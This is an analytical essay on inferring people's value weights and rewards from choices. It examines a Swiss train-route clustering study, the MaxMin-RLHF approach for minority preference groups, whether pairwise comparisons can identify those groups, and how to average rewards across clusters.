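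The scores and weights have to be learned together because knowing how people rank routes on each value is not enough. An example in the paper's supplement can be adapted to trains. Route A is best on time and worst on cost, B is the reverse, and C is in the middle on both. A traveller prefers A to B and B to C. If A scores 1 on time and 0 on cost, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the traveller's preferences. If C instead scores 0.3 on time and 0.7 on cost, the rankings on each value stay the same, but no weights can put C last because its total always lies between those of A and B.

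A drawback of this flexibility is that people's choices help to determine the measure of each value as well as its weight. The sizes of the weights are also hard to interpret. Coherence fixes only the order of routes on each value, so the program could double all the scores for time and reduce the weight on time to compensate. A weight of 0.70 on time therefore does not mean that time makes up 70% of what a group cares about.

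### Nine choices between two trains

Each traveller made nine choices, for a total of 3,492. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of interchanges and headway, which is the interval between trains. According to the website of Apollo, a choice-modelling software package, the average route took about 53 minutes and cost about 20 francs. Headways ranged from 15 to 60 minutes, and routes had up to two interchanges.

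Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three values guided the choices. They defined time efficiency by travel time and cost efficiency by price. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer interchanges. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both, they left the comfort ranking to the program. Nobody asked the travellers to compare routes on any of these values.

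The method represented 80.7% of choices with one group, 81.5% with two and 84.5% with three. The table describes the three groups, with figures averaged over ten runs. The program formed the groups without using the trip purposes or incomes.

| Group | People | Weights on time, cost, comfort | Choices represented | Business trips | Shopping trips | Leisure trips | Household income (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
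| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% | 55% | 75,090 |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% | 49% | 84,128 |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% | 61% | 69,294 |
| Everyone | 388 | – | 84.5% | 9% | 8% | 54% | 76,508 |

The method did not determine the number of groups, because it always used as many as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allowed, whether the maximum was 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12. They attribute this to the grouping step, which assigns each person to the best-fitting group without regard to conciseness. The ratio was highest with two groups, but they preferred three because two hardly improved on one. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means the researchers chose the number of value systems themselves.

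### How much the groups add

Increasing the number of groups from one to three improved the fit by 3.8 percentage points, or about a third of a choice per traveller. Some improvement would occur even if there were no groups, because the program assigns travellers using the same choices on which it then measures the fit. Suppose all the travellers were alike and chose with some randomness, and that one value system predicted each choice correctly 80% of the time and two others 60% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the systems would disagree on 44% to 48% of choices, which is close to the measured conciseness. Assigning each traveller to the system that matched most of her nine choices would raise the average fit from 80% to 83%. Most of the published gain could therefore come from the assignment alone. Predicting a tenth choice from the other nine would be a fairer test, but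 the paper reports no test on held-out choices.

Other versions in the supplement show that the treatment of the value scores mattered more than the number of groups:

| Version | Groups | Choices represented |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the value scores first, then the weights | 1 | 75.0% |
| Learn both together | 1 | 80.7% |
| Learn both together | 3 | 84.5% |
| Enforce the value definitions only weakly | 1 | 89.5% |
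| Enforce the value definitions only weakly | 3 | 86.4% |
| One reward without any values | 1 | 96.4% |

Letting people's choices shape the value scores gained 5.7 points, more than going from one group to three. When the program enforced the value definitions only weakly, one group did better than three. A thorough search that aims only to fit the choices should not produce this result, since all three groups could be given the single group's weights. But the three-group program also had to keep its groups apart, and the single-group runs received about five times as many training steps as any candidate in the main search. The comparison of 80.7% with 84.5% may therefore understate what three groups could achieve.

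The networks contain about 2,700 adjustable numbers, almost as many as there are choices, and each traveller compared different routes. The networks could therefore have memorised many of the answers, so the result of 96.4% does not mean that one reward explains nearly everybody. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept a worse fit in exchange for an explanation in terms of values. But that explanation depends on how good the value scores are, and the comfort score is doubtful.

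With a single group, the program put a weight of 0.99 on comfort and almost nothing on time or cost. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it exploited the 28% of cases in which it could score comfort freely. The comfort network receives all four features of a route, so in these cases it can score the faster or cheaper train as more comfortable whenever travellers tended to choose it. If the program predicted every choice in these cases correctly, it predicted only 73% of the other choices correctly.

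The same freedom affects the largest of the three groups. Its 262 members may care most about comfort, or they may be the people whose choices the most flexible score predicts best. Replacing the free score with a fixed exchange rate between headway and interchanges would help distinguish these possibilities. If many people then moved to another group, the label "comfort" would be misleading.

A more conventional analysis of the same 388 people produced quite different groups. Apollo's *LC_no_covariates* (2025) fits a latent class model, in which each class has its own weights on the four route features. The model is a mixture like the one for drivers, applied to single choices. The two classes contain 51% and 49% of the travellers. The groups of 262, 88 and 38 cannot be merged to give such an even split.

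The two classes differ mainly in how much they mind paying. The ratio of the time and cost weights implies that members of one class would pay about 16 francs to save an hour and members of the other about 44. They would pay about 3.50 and 12 francs respectively to avoid an interchange. Both classes respond clearly to all four features, so there is no sign of a large group that cares almost only about comfort.

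All four weights are larger in the class that is more sensitive to cost. Its members may also choose more consistently, or they may have made shorter trips, on which each minute and franc matters more. The split could therefore partly reflect consistency or circumstances. Separate classes are also not required. Apollo's *MMNL_preference_space_correlated* (2025) models the same travellers with tastes that vary continuously from person to person.

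### Lasting values or the purpose of the trip

Business trips were 143% more common than average in the time group, and shopping trips were 92% more common in the cost group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues present this as evidence that the groups reflect people's intentions. These differences suggest that the groups are not just noise, but also that they reflect the reason for a trip instead of a lasting value. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has good reason to take the faster train, even if she chooses the cheaper one when she pays for herself.

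The evidence is much stronger for business than for shopping. Based on the percentages, about 20 of the survey's 37 business travellers were in the time group, compared with about eight expected by chance. About six of the 32 shoppers were in the cost group, compared with three expected by chance, and there was about an 8% probability of getting six or more by chance. Three quarters of the shoppers were in the comfort group. The paper reports that the pattern was consistent across its ten runs, but all ten used the same people, so this shows that the algorithm is stable but doesn't show whether other shoppers would behave the same way.

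Trip purpose cannot fully explain the groups either, since the roughly 210 leisure travellers were spread across all three, with about 144 in the comfort group, 43 in the time group and 23 in the cost group. Income may explain some of this variation. Households in the time group earned about 10% more than average, and those in the cost group about 9% less. Someone with little money may choose the cheaper train without valuing thrift more than others do.

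These data cannot separate a person's values from the purpose of her trip, because each traveller has only one recorded purpose, which applies to all nine choices. One partial remedy is to let the probability of belonging to a group depend on the trip. Choice Modelling Academy's *Latent class models* (2025), a set of course slides, gives the usual formula:

π_c = exp(M_c) / Σ_k exp(M_k)

Here M_c is a weighted sum of facts about the person, such as age, and about the situation. Apollo's *LC_with_covariates* (2025) applies such a model to the Swiss data. The model can measure how strongly groups are associated with these facts, but not whether the purpose of a trip causes the difference. For example, people whose jobs involve business travel may be more impatient on every trip.

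About 54% of the business travellers were in the time group, compared with 20% of the leisure travellers. As with the hurried drivers, a second record of the same people would help show whether trip purpose or lasting values explain the difference. When the business travellers choose routes for a weekend outing, about 20% of them would fall in the time group if purpose alone explained the difference, but about 54% if lasting values did. The answers should concern real trips that each person makes, since people imagining a business trip might only describe what they think business travellers do.

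*Surveying and analysing mode and route choices in Switzerland 2010*, by Weis, Kowald and colleagues, describes a five-yearly national survey in which people report one day's travel. In 2010 and 2015, a further survey added stated choices between hypothetical options. Researchers could start with these travel diaries, using them to find people who travel for several purposes and then asking them about each.

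Other researchers give similar clusters more modest names. Van Kasteren, Vredenborg and colleagues (2026) used a choice experiment and latent classes to study how public-transport users react to disruptions. They describe their classes as decision strategies, such as waiting or rerouting efficiently, and treat behaviour as dependent on context. A traveller's strategy can change with the situation even if their values stay the same.

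### From single choices to sequences

Two papers from February 2026 extend the method to sequences of decisions, though neither uses human data. The first, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), keeps the groups but replaces routes with whole trajectories. Each value gets its own reward function, and each group gets a policy as well as a set of weights.

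The new method starts from the groups that the 2025 algorithm finds in a fixed set of comparisons. It then generates trajectories in the simulated environment, has some of the people compare them, and updates the rewards, groups and policies. The new comparisons correct the rewards in situations the original ones did not cover.

The tests used two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters balanced professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination against the safety of pedestrians and a smooth ride. On comparisons not used in training, the methods represented the following shares of preferences:

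| Method | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method without built-in clustering | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The firefighters had five true value systems, and the new method found four in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. The drivers had 14, but the method found only four to six. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences, in which case merging those value systems loses little.

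They also trained policies on the rewards that the 2025 method had learned. These policies performed very badly in both societies, and the authors conclude that the rewards did not generalise. The lack of a held-out test on the Swiss data is therefore more worrying, although predicting another choice between two trains is easier than controlling a firefighter.

The other extension, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), returns to demonstrations. Its method first learns a reward for each value from comparisons of how much better one trajectory is than another. It then uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer one person's weights from behaviour. The method handles one simulated person at a time and does no clustering. In the experiments, it received the exact frequencies of states and actions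 under each person's true policy, which is like having unlimited demonstrations.

For firefighters, the inferred weights were very close to the true ones. True weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, came out as 0.201 and 0.800. The second environment was a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments, where drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. For one driver with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but the inferred weights still led to the same routes.

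Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that roads with lower fuel consumption also tend to be faster, so drivers who care about fuel and drivers who care about speed often choose the same roads. The method therefore assigned some weight to sustainability for a driver who cared nothing about it. This error is harmless for predicting her routes on this map, but it would matter to someone using the weights to describe what she values, or to predict her choices after the spread of electric cars had weakened the link between speed and fuel.

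### Whether everyone means the same by a value

The strongest argument for a shared grounding is that weights are hard to compare without one. If one traveller means few interchanges by "comfort" and another means frequent trains, they may want different things even if they give comfort equal weight. Sharing the measures also reduces the data needed, since nine choices per person are too few to learn each person's own meaning for every value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that some fields have agreed meanings for values, such as autonomy and beneficence in medicine.

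They also give an example that counts against the assumption. Fairness may mean balancing what people give and receive, or it may mean dividing work equally. Two colleagues who care equally about fairness could then disagree about who should do a task. A method with one shared measure of fairness could only explain this by a difference in weights, and the result might be that one of them wrongly appears to care less about fairness. The authors accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

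Such a mistake could arise in the Swiss study. The researchers counted a short headway as a form of comfort, but a traveller may want frequent trains because she hates wasting time. Her choices would then make her more likely to be placed in the comfort group, although she would say she wanted to save time.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the World Values Survey, which finds that opinions differ between countries, as evidence that people weigh values differently. But people may also give different answers about a value's importance because they understand the value differently, and the survey responses alone do not show which explanation is right.

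Coherence can in principle test the assumption of a shared grounding, because it measures how well one grounding matches everybody's judgements about each value. The Swiss experiment reached a perfect coherence of 1, but the judgements came from the researchers' rules, so travellers could not disagree. Even with judgements from the travellers themselves, an average could hide a minority. If 38 of the 388 travellers meant something else by comfort and disagreed with the shared measure half the time, its coherence would still be 0.95. Reporting coherence separately for each person would reveal such a minority.

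## One reward fitted to two groups of users

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted the Swiss study's grouping step from work on language models. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues argued that when groups want different answers from a model, a single reward learned from their preferences cannot serve them all. They used EM to find the groups and proposed training the model for whichever group fares worst.

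### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to adapt a language model to what people want. Annotators see a prompt x with two answers, y₁ and y₂, and say which they prefer. A reward function r scores each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

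This is the noisy-choice model with two actions, β = 1 and no later consequences. If y₁ scores 2 points more than y₂, the annotator prefers y₁ with probability 0.88. The developer fits the reward by maximum likelihood, as in MLIRL.

The developer then trains the language model, which is the policy π, to maximise

F(π) = E[r(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from it. The weight κ, which Chakraborty and colleagues call β, limits that movement. The best policy's probability for each answer is π_ref's probability multiplied by exp(r/κ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

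### What a pooled fit aims at

Suppose group u makes up a share ρ_u of the annotators, and its members prefer y₁ with probability p_u. An annotator picked at random prefers y₁ with probability

p* = Σ_u ρ_u p_u

Chakraborty and colleagues show that when one reward is fitted to everyone's comparisons, the target is the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of annotators. The likelihood of anonymous data depends only on how often each answer won, not on who chose it. If 80% of annotators prefer y₁ with probability 0.9 and the other 20% prefer it with probability 0.2, the target is 0.76.

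The paper's lemma that the fit matches the mixture exactly is true for one pair of answers but usually false for three or more. Suppose half of the users score a short answer 4, a medium one 2 and a long one 0, while the other half do not care about length. Short then beats medium 69% of the time, and medium beats long equally often. A single reward that matched both figures would predict that short beats long 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not in general a Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows when a single reward is appropriate.

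When no reward fits exactly, the compromise depends on which answers the developer compared. With enough data, the pooled reward ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, so changing the mix of alternatives can change the ranking. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one group scores three answers 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group scores them 3, 9 and 4. Raising the frequency of the third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The researchers also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in American opinion surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of the options for 306 questions, and the top option for 136.

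The pooled reward also differs from the average of the groups' rewards. According to *The Sign Estimator*, it gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the pooled reward the utility of a "mythical" user, since it may match nobody in the population.

### How far the pooled reward misses each group

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower bound on the distance between the weights of the pooled reward, θ*, and those of a group's own reward, θ_u:

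‖θ* − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − ρ_u) / (4D)

D is the greatest length of any answer's feature vector, and ε measures how distinct the group is. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair of answers is the difference between their probabilities of preferring y₁. With more groups, ε is the distance from u to a chosen comparison group j, minus the largest distance from any other group to j. The bound applies only if this difference is positive.

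In the two-group case, the bound comes from the difference between the pooled probability and p_u, which is exactly (1 − ρ_u) times the gap between the groups. In the example the gap is 0.7, so the pooled probability is off by 0.14 for the majority and 0.56 for the minority. The factor 4D converts this error in probability into an error in the weights. There may be no bound for a group whose preferences lie between those of two others. If some users like long answers, some like short ones and some like medium ones, the pooled reward might suit the users who like medium ones very well.

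The main theorem concerns the trained model. It defines the alignment gap as F_u(π_u) − F_u(π_pooled), where F_u is the objective with group u's reward, π_u is the best policy for that reward, and π_pooled is the best policy for the pooled one. The published bound is

gap ≥ λε(1 − ρ_u) / (64κ²LD²)

λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is low when the answers hardly vary in some direction. L is 1/c, where c is the lowest probability that the policies give to any answer.

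The last step of the proof should square the bound on the weights but doesn't. Correcting this changes ε(1 − ρ_u) to ε²(1 − ρ_u)², so a value of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The guaranteed loss also falls as L rises, and language models give most strings of words almost no probability. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss, though smaller and more distinct groups do tend to lose more, as it implies.

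### What is impossible

An exact formula for the loss is simpler than the bound. Substituting the best policy for group u into the objective gives, for any policy π,

F_u(π_u) − F_u(π) = κ KL(π ‖ π_u)

The right side is zero only when π and π_u are the same. If two groups have different best policies, any one policy will be worse than the best for at least one group. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but the same limit applies to their remedy because it also produces one policy for everybody, and only a model that answers different users differently can avoid it.

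A single policy can still divide the loss roughly evenly between the groups, and the total may be small if their wishes are compatible. For example, a short, cheerful answer can satisfy both someone who wants cheerful answers and someone who wants short ones. But a single explanation usually cannot satisfy both someone who wants it written for a child and someone who wants it written for a specialist.

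### Positive reviews and short ones

The first experiment used compatible preferences. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned to write film reviews from comparisons made by two artificial groups. The majority, 80%, preferred whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier rated more positive, regardless of length. The other 20% preferred the shorter review, regardless of sentiment.

After training on the pooled reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The maximin version wrote positive, short reviews. The theory doesn't fully explain the pooled model's longer reviews. If the minority always chose the shorter of two equally positive reviews and the majority chose at random, users overall would choose the shorter one 60% of the time, so the pooled reward should still slightly favour brevity. Perhaps longer reviews had more room for praise,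 and the gain in sentiment outweighed the small penalty for length.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated this experiment with different group sizes. The maximin policy served the two groups almost equally well only when the minority's share was at least about 20%. With a smaller minority, the separate reward model had too little data to learn what the minority wanted. The 80/20 split in the original experiment was therefore close to the most unequal split at which the method works well.

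### Sixty simulated users

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed groups. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student could understand. The second pair differed over whether answers should be concise or thorough, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators, using a one-line instruction for each group.

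Chakraborty and colleagues first fitted a single reward to mixtures of the schoolchild and PhD groups in different proportions. The table shows how often this reward predicted each group's choices when the schoolchild group was the majority.

| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
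| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, because it followed the majority, who often preferred the answer the minority rejected. Most of this loss of accuracy had already occurred at 2 to 1.

The overall figures average the two groups with equal weight, whatever their shares of the training data. A developer would more likely test the reward on data with the same mix as the training data. At 10 to 1, accuracy on that data would be 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups, so the developer could not tell from overall accuracy that the reward was failing the minority.

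To find the groups, the researchers used the same kind of EM as in the Swiss study, which assigns each person entirely to one cluster. By the fourth round, EM had sorted all 60 training users correctly. This was an easy test because the two groups had 30 users each, the researchers set K to 2, and everyone in a group followed the same instruction. The researchers did not report testing EM on groups with a size ratio of 10 to 1, where finding the minority would matter most.

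They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, judged by each group's standards. In the pooled rows, the left-hand group of each pair is the majority.

| Policy | Schoolchild | PhD | Concise | Thorough | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
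| Pooled, 1 : 1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2 : 1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6 : 1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10 : 1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The maximin policy beat the original model for all six groups. At a 10 to 1 ratio of majority to minority, the pooled policy made the answers worse for all three minorities. Protecting the minorities did not measurably hurt the majorities, which is surprising because the groups wanted opposite things. Training may have improved the answers in ways that both groups liked.

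Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. For the minorities, the maximin policy's win rate averaged 12 points higher than the 10 to 1 policy's, which is suggestive. But the maximin policy seems to have used rewards learned from the balanced set of 60 users, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled policy trained on equal groups, which it led by an average of only 3 points. Because GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the experiment also provides little evidence about human minorities. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) likewise found that a single reward serves minority groups worse, but it also used controlled preferences and fixed clusters.

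### Training for the worst-off group

The maximin rule chooses the policy whose lowest group reward is as high as possible:

max_π min_u { E[r_u(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

In each round of training, the algorithm calculates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then improves the policy for the group with the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which is to judge a society by its worst-off members.

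The shares ρ_u do not appear in the rule, so a tiny group can decide the outcome. Suppose one policy gives 99 users a reward of 10 and the last user 1, while another gives all 100 a reward of 2. Maximin chooses the second. An egalitarian may accept that if the last user has a real need, but that user's cluster might also be an error. In the driving test by Rajasekaran and colleagues, three small clusters matched neither of the true styles, and under maximin any of them could have determined the policy.

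Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their version of the problem, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred distribution of answers has the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Careless annotators who click almost at random produce a nearly flat reward, and hence a spread-out distribution. The rule is therefore especially likely to treat them as the worst off, and may train the model for preferences they do not have.

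An analyst can require that a cluster predict its members' choices on held-out comparisons before including it in the maximin rule. A minimum cluster size would also remove many false clusters, but it would exclude the smallest minorities. Alternatively, the developer can replace maximin with a less extreme rule. *Projection Optimization* (2025) places maximin at the extreme end, p = −∞, of a family of rules for combining rewards. Less extreme values of p can give low rewards extra weight without making the result depend only on the lowest one.

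Mukherjee and colleagues address the shortage of minority data by building every group's reward from the same set of traits, which they learn from everyone's comparisons. Each group then needs only its own weights for the traits, much as the Swiss travellers shared measures of each value. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over maximin with separate rewards. The method works only to the extent that the groups share traits.

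Another objection is that maximin compares rewards between groups, although comparisons of answers do not determine a reward's zero point. Suppose group A scores a short answer 3 and a long one 0, while group B scores them 1 and 2. Maximin picks the short answer because its lowest score is 1, while the long answer's is 0. Adding 5 to both of A's scores changes none of A's choices, but the lowest scores become 1 and 2, so maximin picks the long answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. They conclude that maximin is not well defined for this kind of data.

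The objection holds for raw rewards, but measuring each group's loss from its own best policy removes the arbitrary constant. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes minimising the largest such loss, known as regret. In the example, A loses nothing and B loses 1 point with the short answer, while A loses 3 points and B loses nothing with the long one. The rule therefore picks the short answer, whatever constants one adds to the rewards. The theorem does not apply to regret, because regret depends on a group's best answer as well as on the answer under consideration. Regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards, so a group that chooses more consistently can appear to lose more. A tiny cluster can also determine which answer the rule picks.

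In a test on simulated annotators based on opinion polls from four countries, the regret rule reduced the largest loss of any inferred group from 3.18, with a single pooled policy, to 1.73. In a test with three artificial personalities, it reduced the largest loss from 4.14 to 3.44.

### Whether comparisons reveal the groups

All these remedies require either known groups or enough data to find them. As with drivers recorded at a single gap, one choice between two answers from each person is not enough in general, however many people take part. Suppose 50% of users like short answers, 30% like long ones equally strongly, and 20% do not care. The 30% cancel out an equal number of those who like short answers, so the results are the same as if 20% liked short answers and 80% did not care. The data therefore cannot reveal the 30% who like long answers. Chidambaram and colleagues prove the point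 with two equal-sized groups whose weights are exact opposites, so that every comparison splits 50–50.

Offering three answers instead of two can solve this problem. If people who like short answers score short, medium and long answers 2, 0 and −2, and people who like long answers score them −2, 0 and 2, the first population chooses the medium answer 16% of the time and the second 29%. This is because people with either preference avoid the medium answer, while people who do not care about length choose it as often as each of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics showing that, with unlimited people, one choice among three answers from each person identifies the whole distribution of weights.

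The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers vary enough, and that what people see does not depend on their tastes. It also excludes some distributions with extreme weights. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different model of choice, in which people's rewards for different answers vary together. It finds that comparisons of two answers are insufficient, but that having people choose the best of three is enough.

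Knowing the distribution does not reveal who belongs to which group. In the first population, someone who chose the medium answer could belong to any of the three groups, none with a probability above one half. The gain from a third option was also modest in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. The table shows how often the best policy found for each personality ranked the preferred answer higher.

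| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True groups supplied | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

EM did little better than chance on the opposite pair with two options. It did somewhat better with three, but still far worse than the result with known groups, which also used much more data.

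Many varied comparisons from the same person also work, because they determine that person's weights. The number needed grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic language model. Finding groups added little in the opinion-poll test, where each simulated user answered 32 questions. EM's policies ranked the preferred answer higher 73.5% of the time on average, compared with 73.0% for the pooled policy.

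### Asking the same person twice

Anonymous comparisons do not show why people disagree. A 50–50 split may mean that half the population always prefers one answer and half the other, that everyone chooses at random, or that everyone considers the answers equal and the form did not allow a tie. Only the first case would justify separate clusters, but *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish the three cases.

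Repeating the question helps. If people have lasting and opposite preferences, two different people disagree half the time, but the same person never disagrees with herself. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%. In general,

D_different − D_same = τ/2

where D_different and D_same are the rates of disagreement between two people and between one person's two answers. The quantity τ is the variance between people in their average answer, scored as 1 or −1. If the gap is close to zero, there are no lasting differences on that question for a clustering method to find. An option to declare a tie measures how many people have no preference.

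This test assumes that a person's two answers are independent given her preference. Someone who remembers her first answer may simply repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a lasting preference. Waiting a few weeks before asking again, or rewording the question, would reduce this problem.

A developer who only wants to know which answer is best on average does not need to identify the groups, but does need more than one comparison from each person. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the best average answer, and show that pairs of comparisons from the same person allow a partial correction. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons it takes to rank AI models by average utility. If the smallest difference between two models is Δ,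 the number of comparisons needed per person and task grows as 1/Δ² with a simple method and as log(1/Δ) with the best methods. Making the difference ten times smaller multiplies the first requirement by 100, but adds only a fixed number of comparisons to the second.

Separating even two groups without further assumptions takes three choices per person in the same situation, and existing data rarely contain so many. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. It had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, and the votes were mostly on whatever prompts the users typed rather than on the same situation.

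## Averaging the rewards of different clusters

Finding the clusters does not settle what a machine should do with them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, like Choi and Kim, finish by averaging the clusters' rewards to serve one new driver whose aim is uncertain. The same formula can combine the aims of a whole population, but that use is much harder to defend.

### The merged reward for a new demonstration

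Suppose EM has produced K rewards with shares ρ₁ to ρ_K, and a new driver supplies a demonstration ξ. The E-step formula gives the probability p_k that she has the kth reward. Let f_π(s, a) be the fraction of the time, with later steps discounted, that a policy π spends taking action a in state s. If her reward is r_k, the policy is worth Σ f_π(s, a) r_k(s, a) to her. Since nobody knows k, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues choose the policy with the highest expected value:

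Σ_k p_k Σ_(s,a) f_π(s, a) r_k(s, a) = Σ_(s,a) f_π(s, a) r′(s, a), where r′ = Σ_k p_k r_k

The two sums can be swapped because f_π depends on the policy and not on the reward. The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the best policy for the merged reward r′, so the program has to plan only once.

This assumes that the new driver belongs to one of the known clusters. Choi and Kim allow for a new reward as well. Their sampler produces M samples, each with its own clusters, and they estimate the driver's reward by its posterior mean:

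r̄ = (1/Z) [αP(ξ|r̂) r̂ + (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k n_ik P(ξ|r_ik) r_ik]

Here n_ik is the number of demonstrations in cluster k of sample i, r_ik is that cluster's reward, r̂ is the best estimate of the reward from the new demonstration alone, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. For example, suppose there is a single sample with clusters of six and three drives, and α = 1. If the new drive has likelihood 0.01 under the first cluster's reward, 0.002 under the second's and 0.02 under r̂, the three rewards get weights of 0.70, 0.07 and 0.23.

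The r̂ term is an approximation that overestimates the probability of new aims. An exact calculation would use the drive's average likelihood over all the rewards the prior allows, which is usually far lower than its likelihood under the best-fitting reward. Choi and Kim's highway test could not show whether this matters, because all the new drives came from one of the three known drivers.

In practice, neither method averages much when demonstrations are long, because one cluster's reward gets nearly all the weight. The good results on new drives are evidence that the methods can recognise a driver's cluster, but they provide little evidence about mixing rewards.

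### One uncertain passenger or a full shuttle

Suppose a shuttle can take a fast route (A), a scenic route (B) or a fairly fast road with some views (C). Sixty per cent of passengers belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2:

| Route | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If a single passenger boards and nothing is known about her, p₁ is 0.6 and the merged reward is the last column. C is then the best choice, as it is for any p₁ between 0.3 and 0.7. If she has chosen A for herself once, with β = 1, p₁ rises above 0.999. The shuttle should then take A instead of the compromise C, because little uncertainty about her remains.

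Now suppose the shuttle is full. The arithmetic is the same, but 0.6 and 0.4 are now shares of people, and more data will not move them towards 0 or 1. Taking A would have given the single passenger a 60% chance of 10, but on the full shuttle it gives group 1 10 and group 2 nothing. Using a weighted sum here means counting one person's gain as making up for another's loss.

Even for the single passenger, averaging the two candidate rewards is sound only if they use the same scale. Multiplying one reward by a number can change the choice, although adding constants or shaping terms cannot.

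### Averaging actions, rewards or data

People use "averaging" for three operations that fail in different ways. Averaging actions is the most obviously dangerous, because the average of steering left and steering right around an obstacle can be steering straight into it. Blending latent codes can cause the same problem. Averaging rewards avoids it. If one group values passing on the left at 10, passing on the right at 6 and a collision at −100, and the other group has the first two reversed, the averages are 8, 8 and −100, so the planner picks one side.

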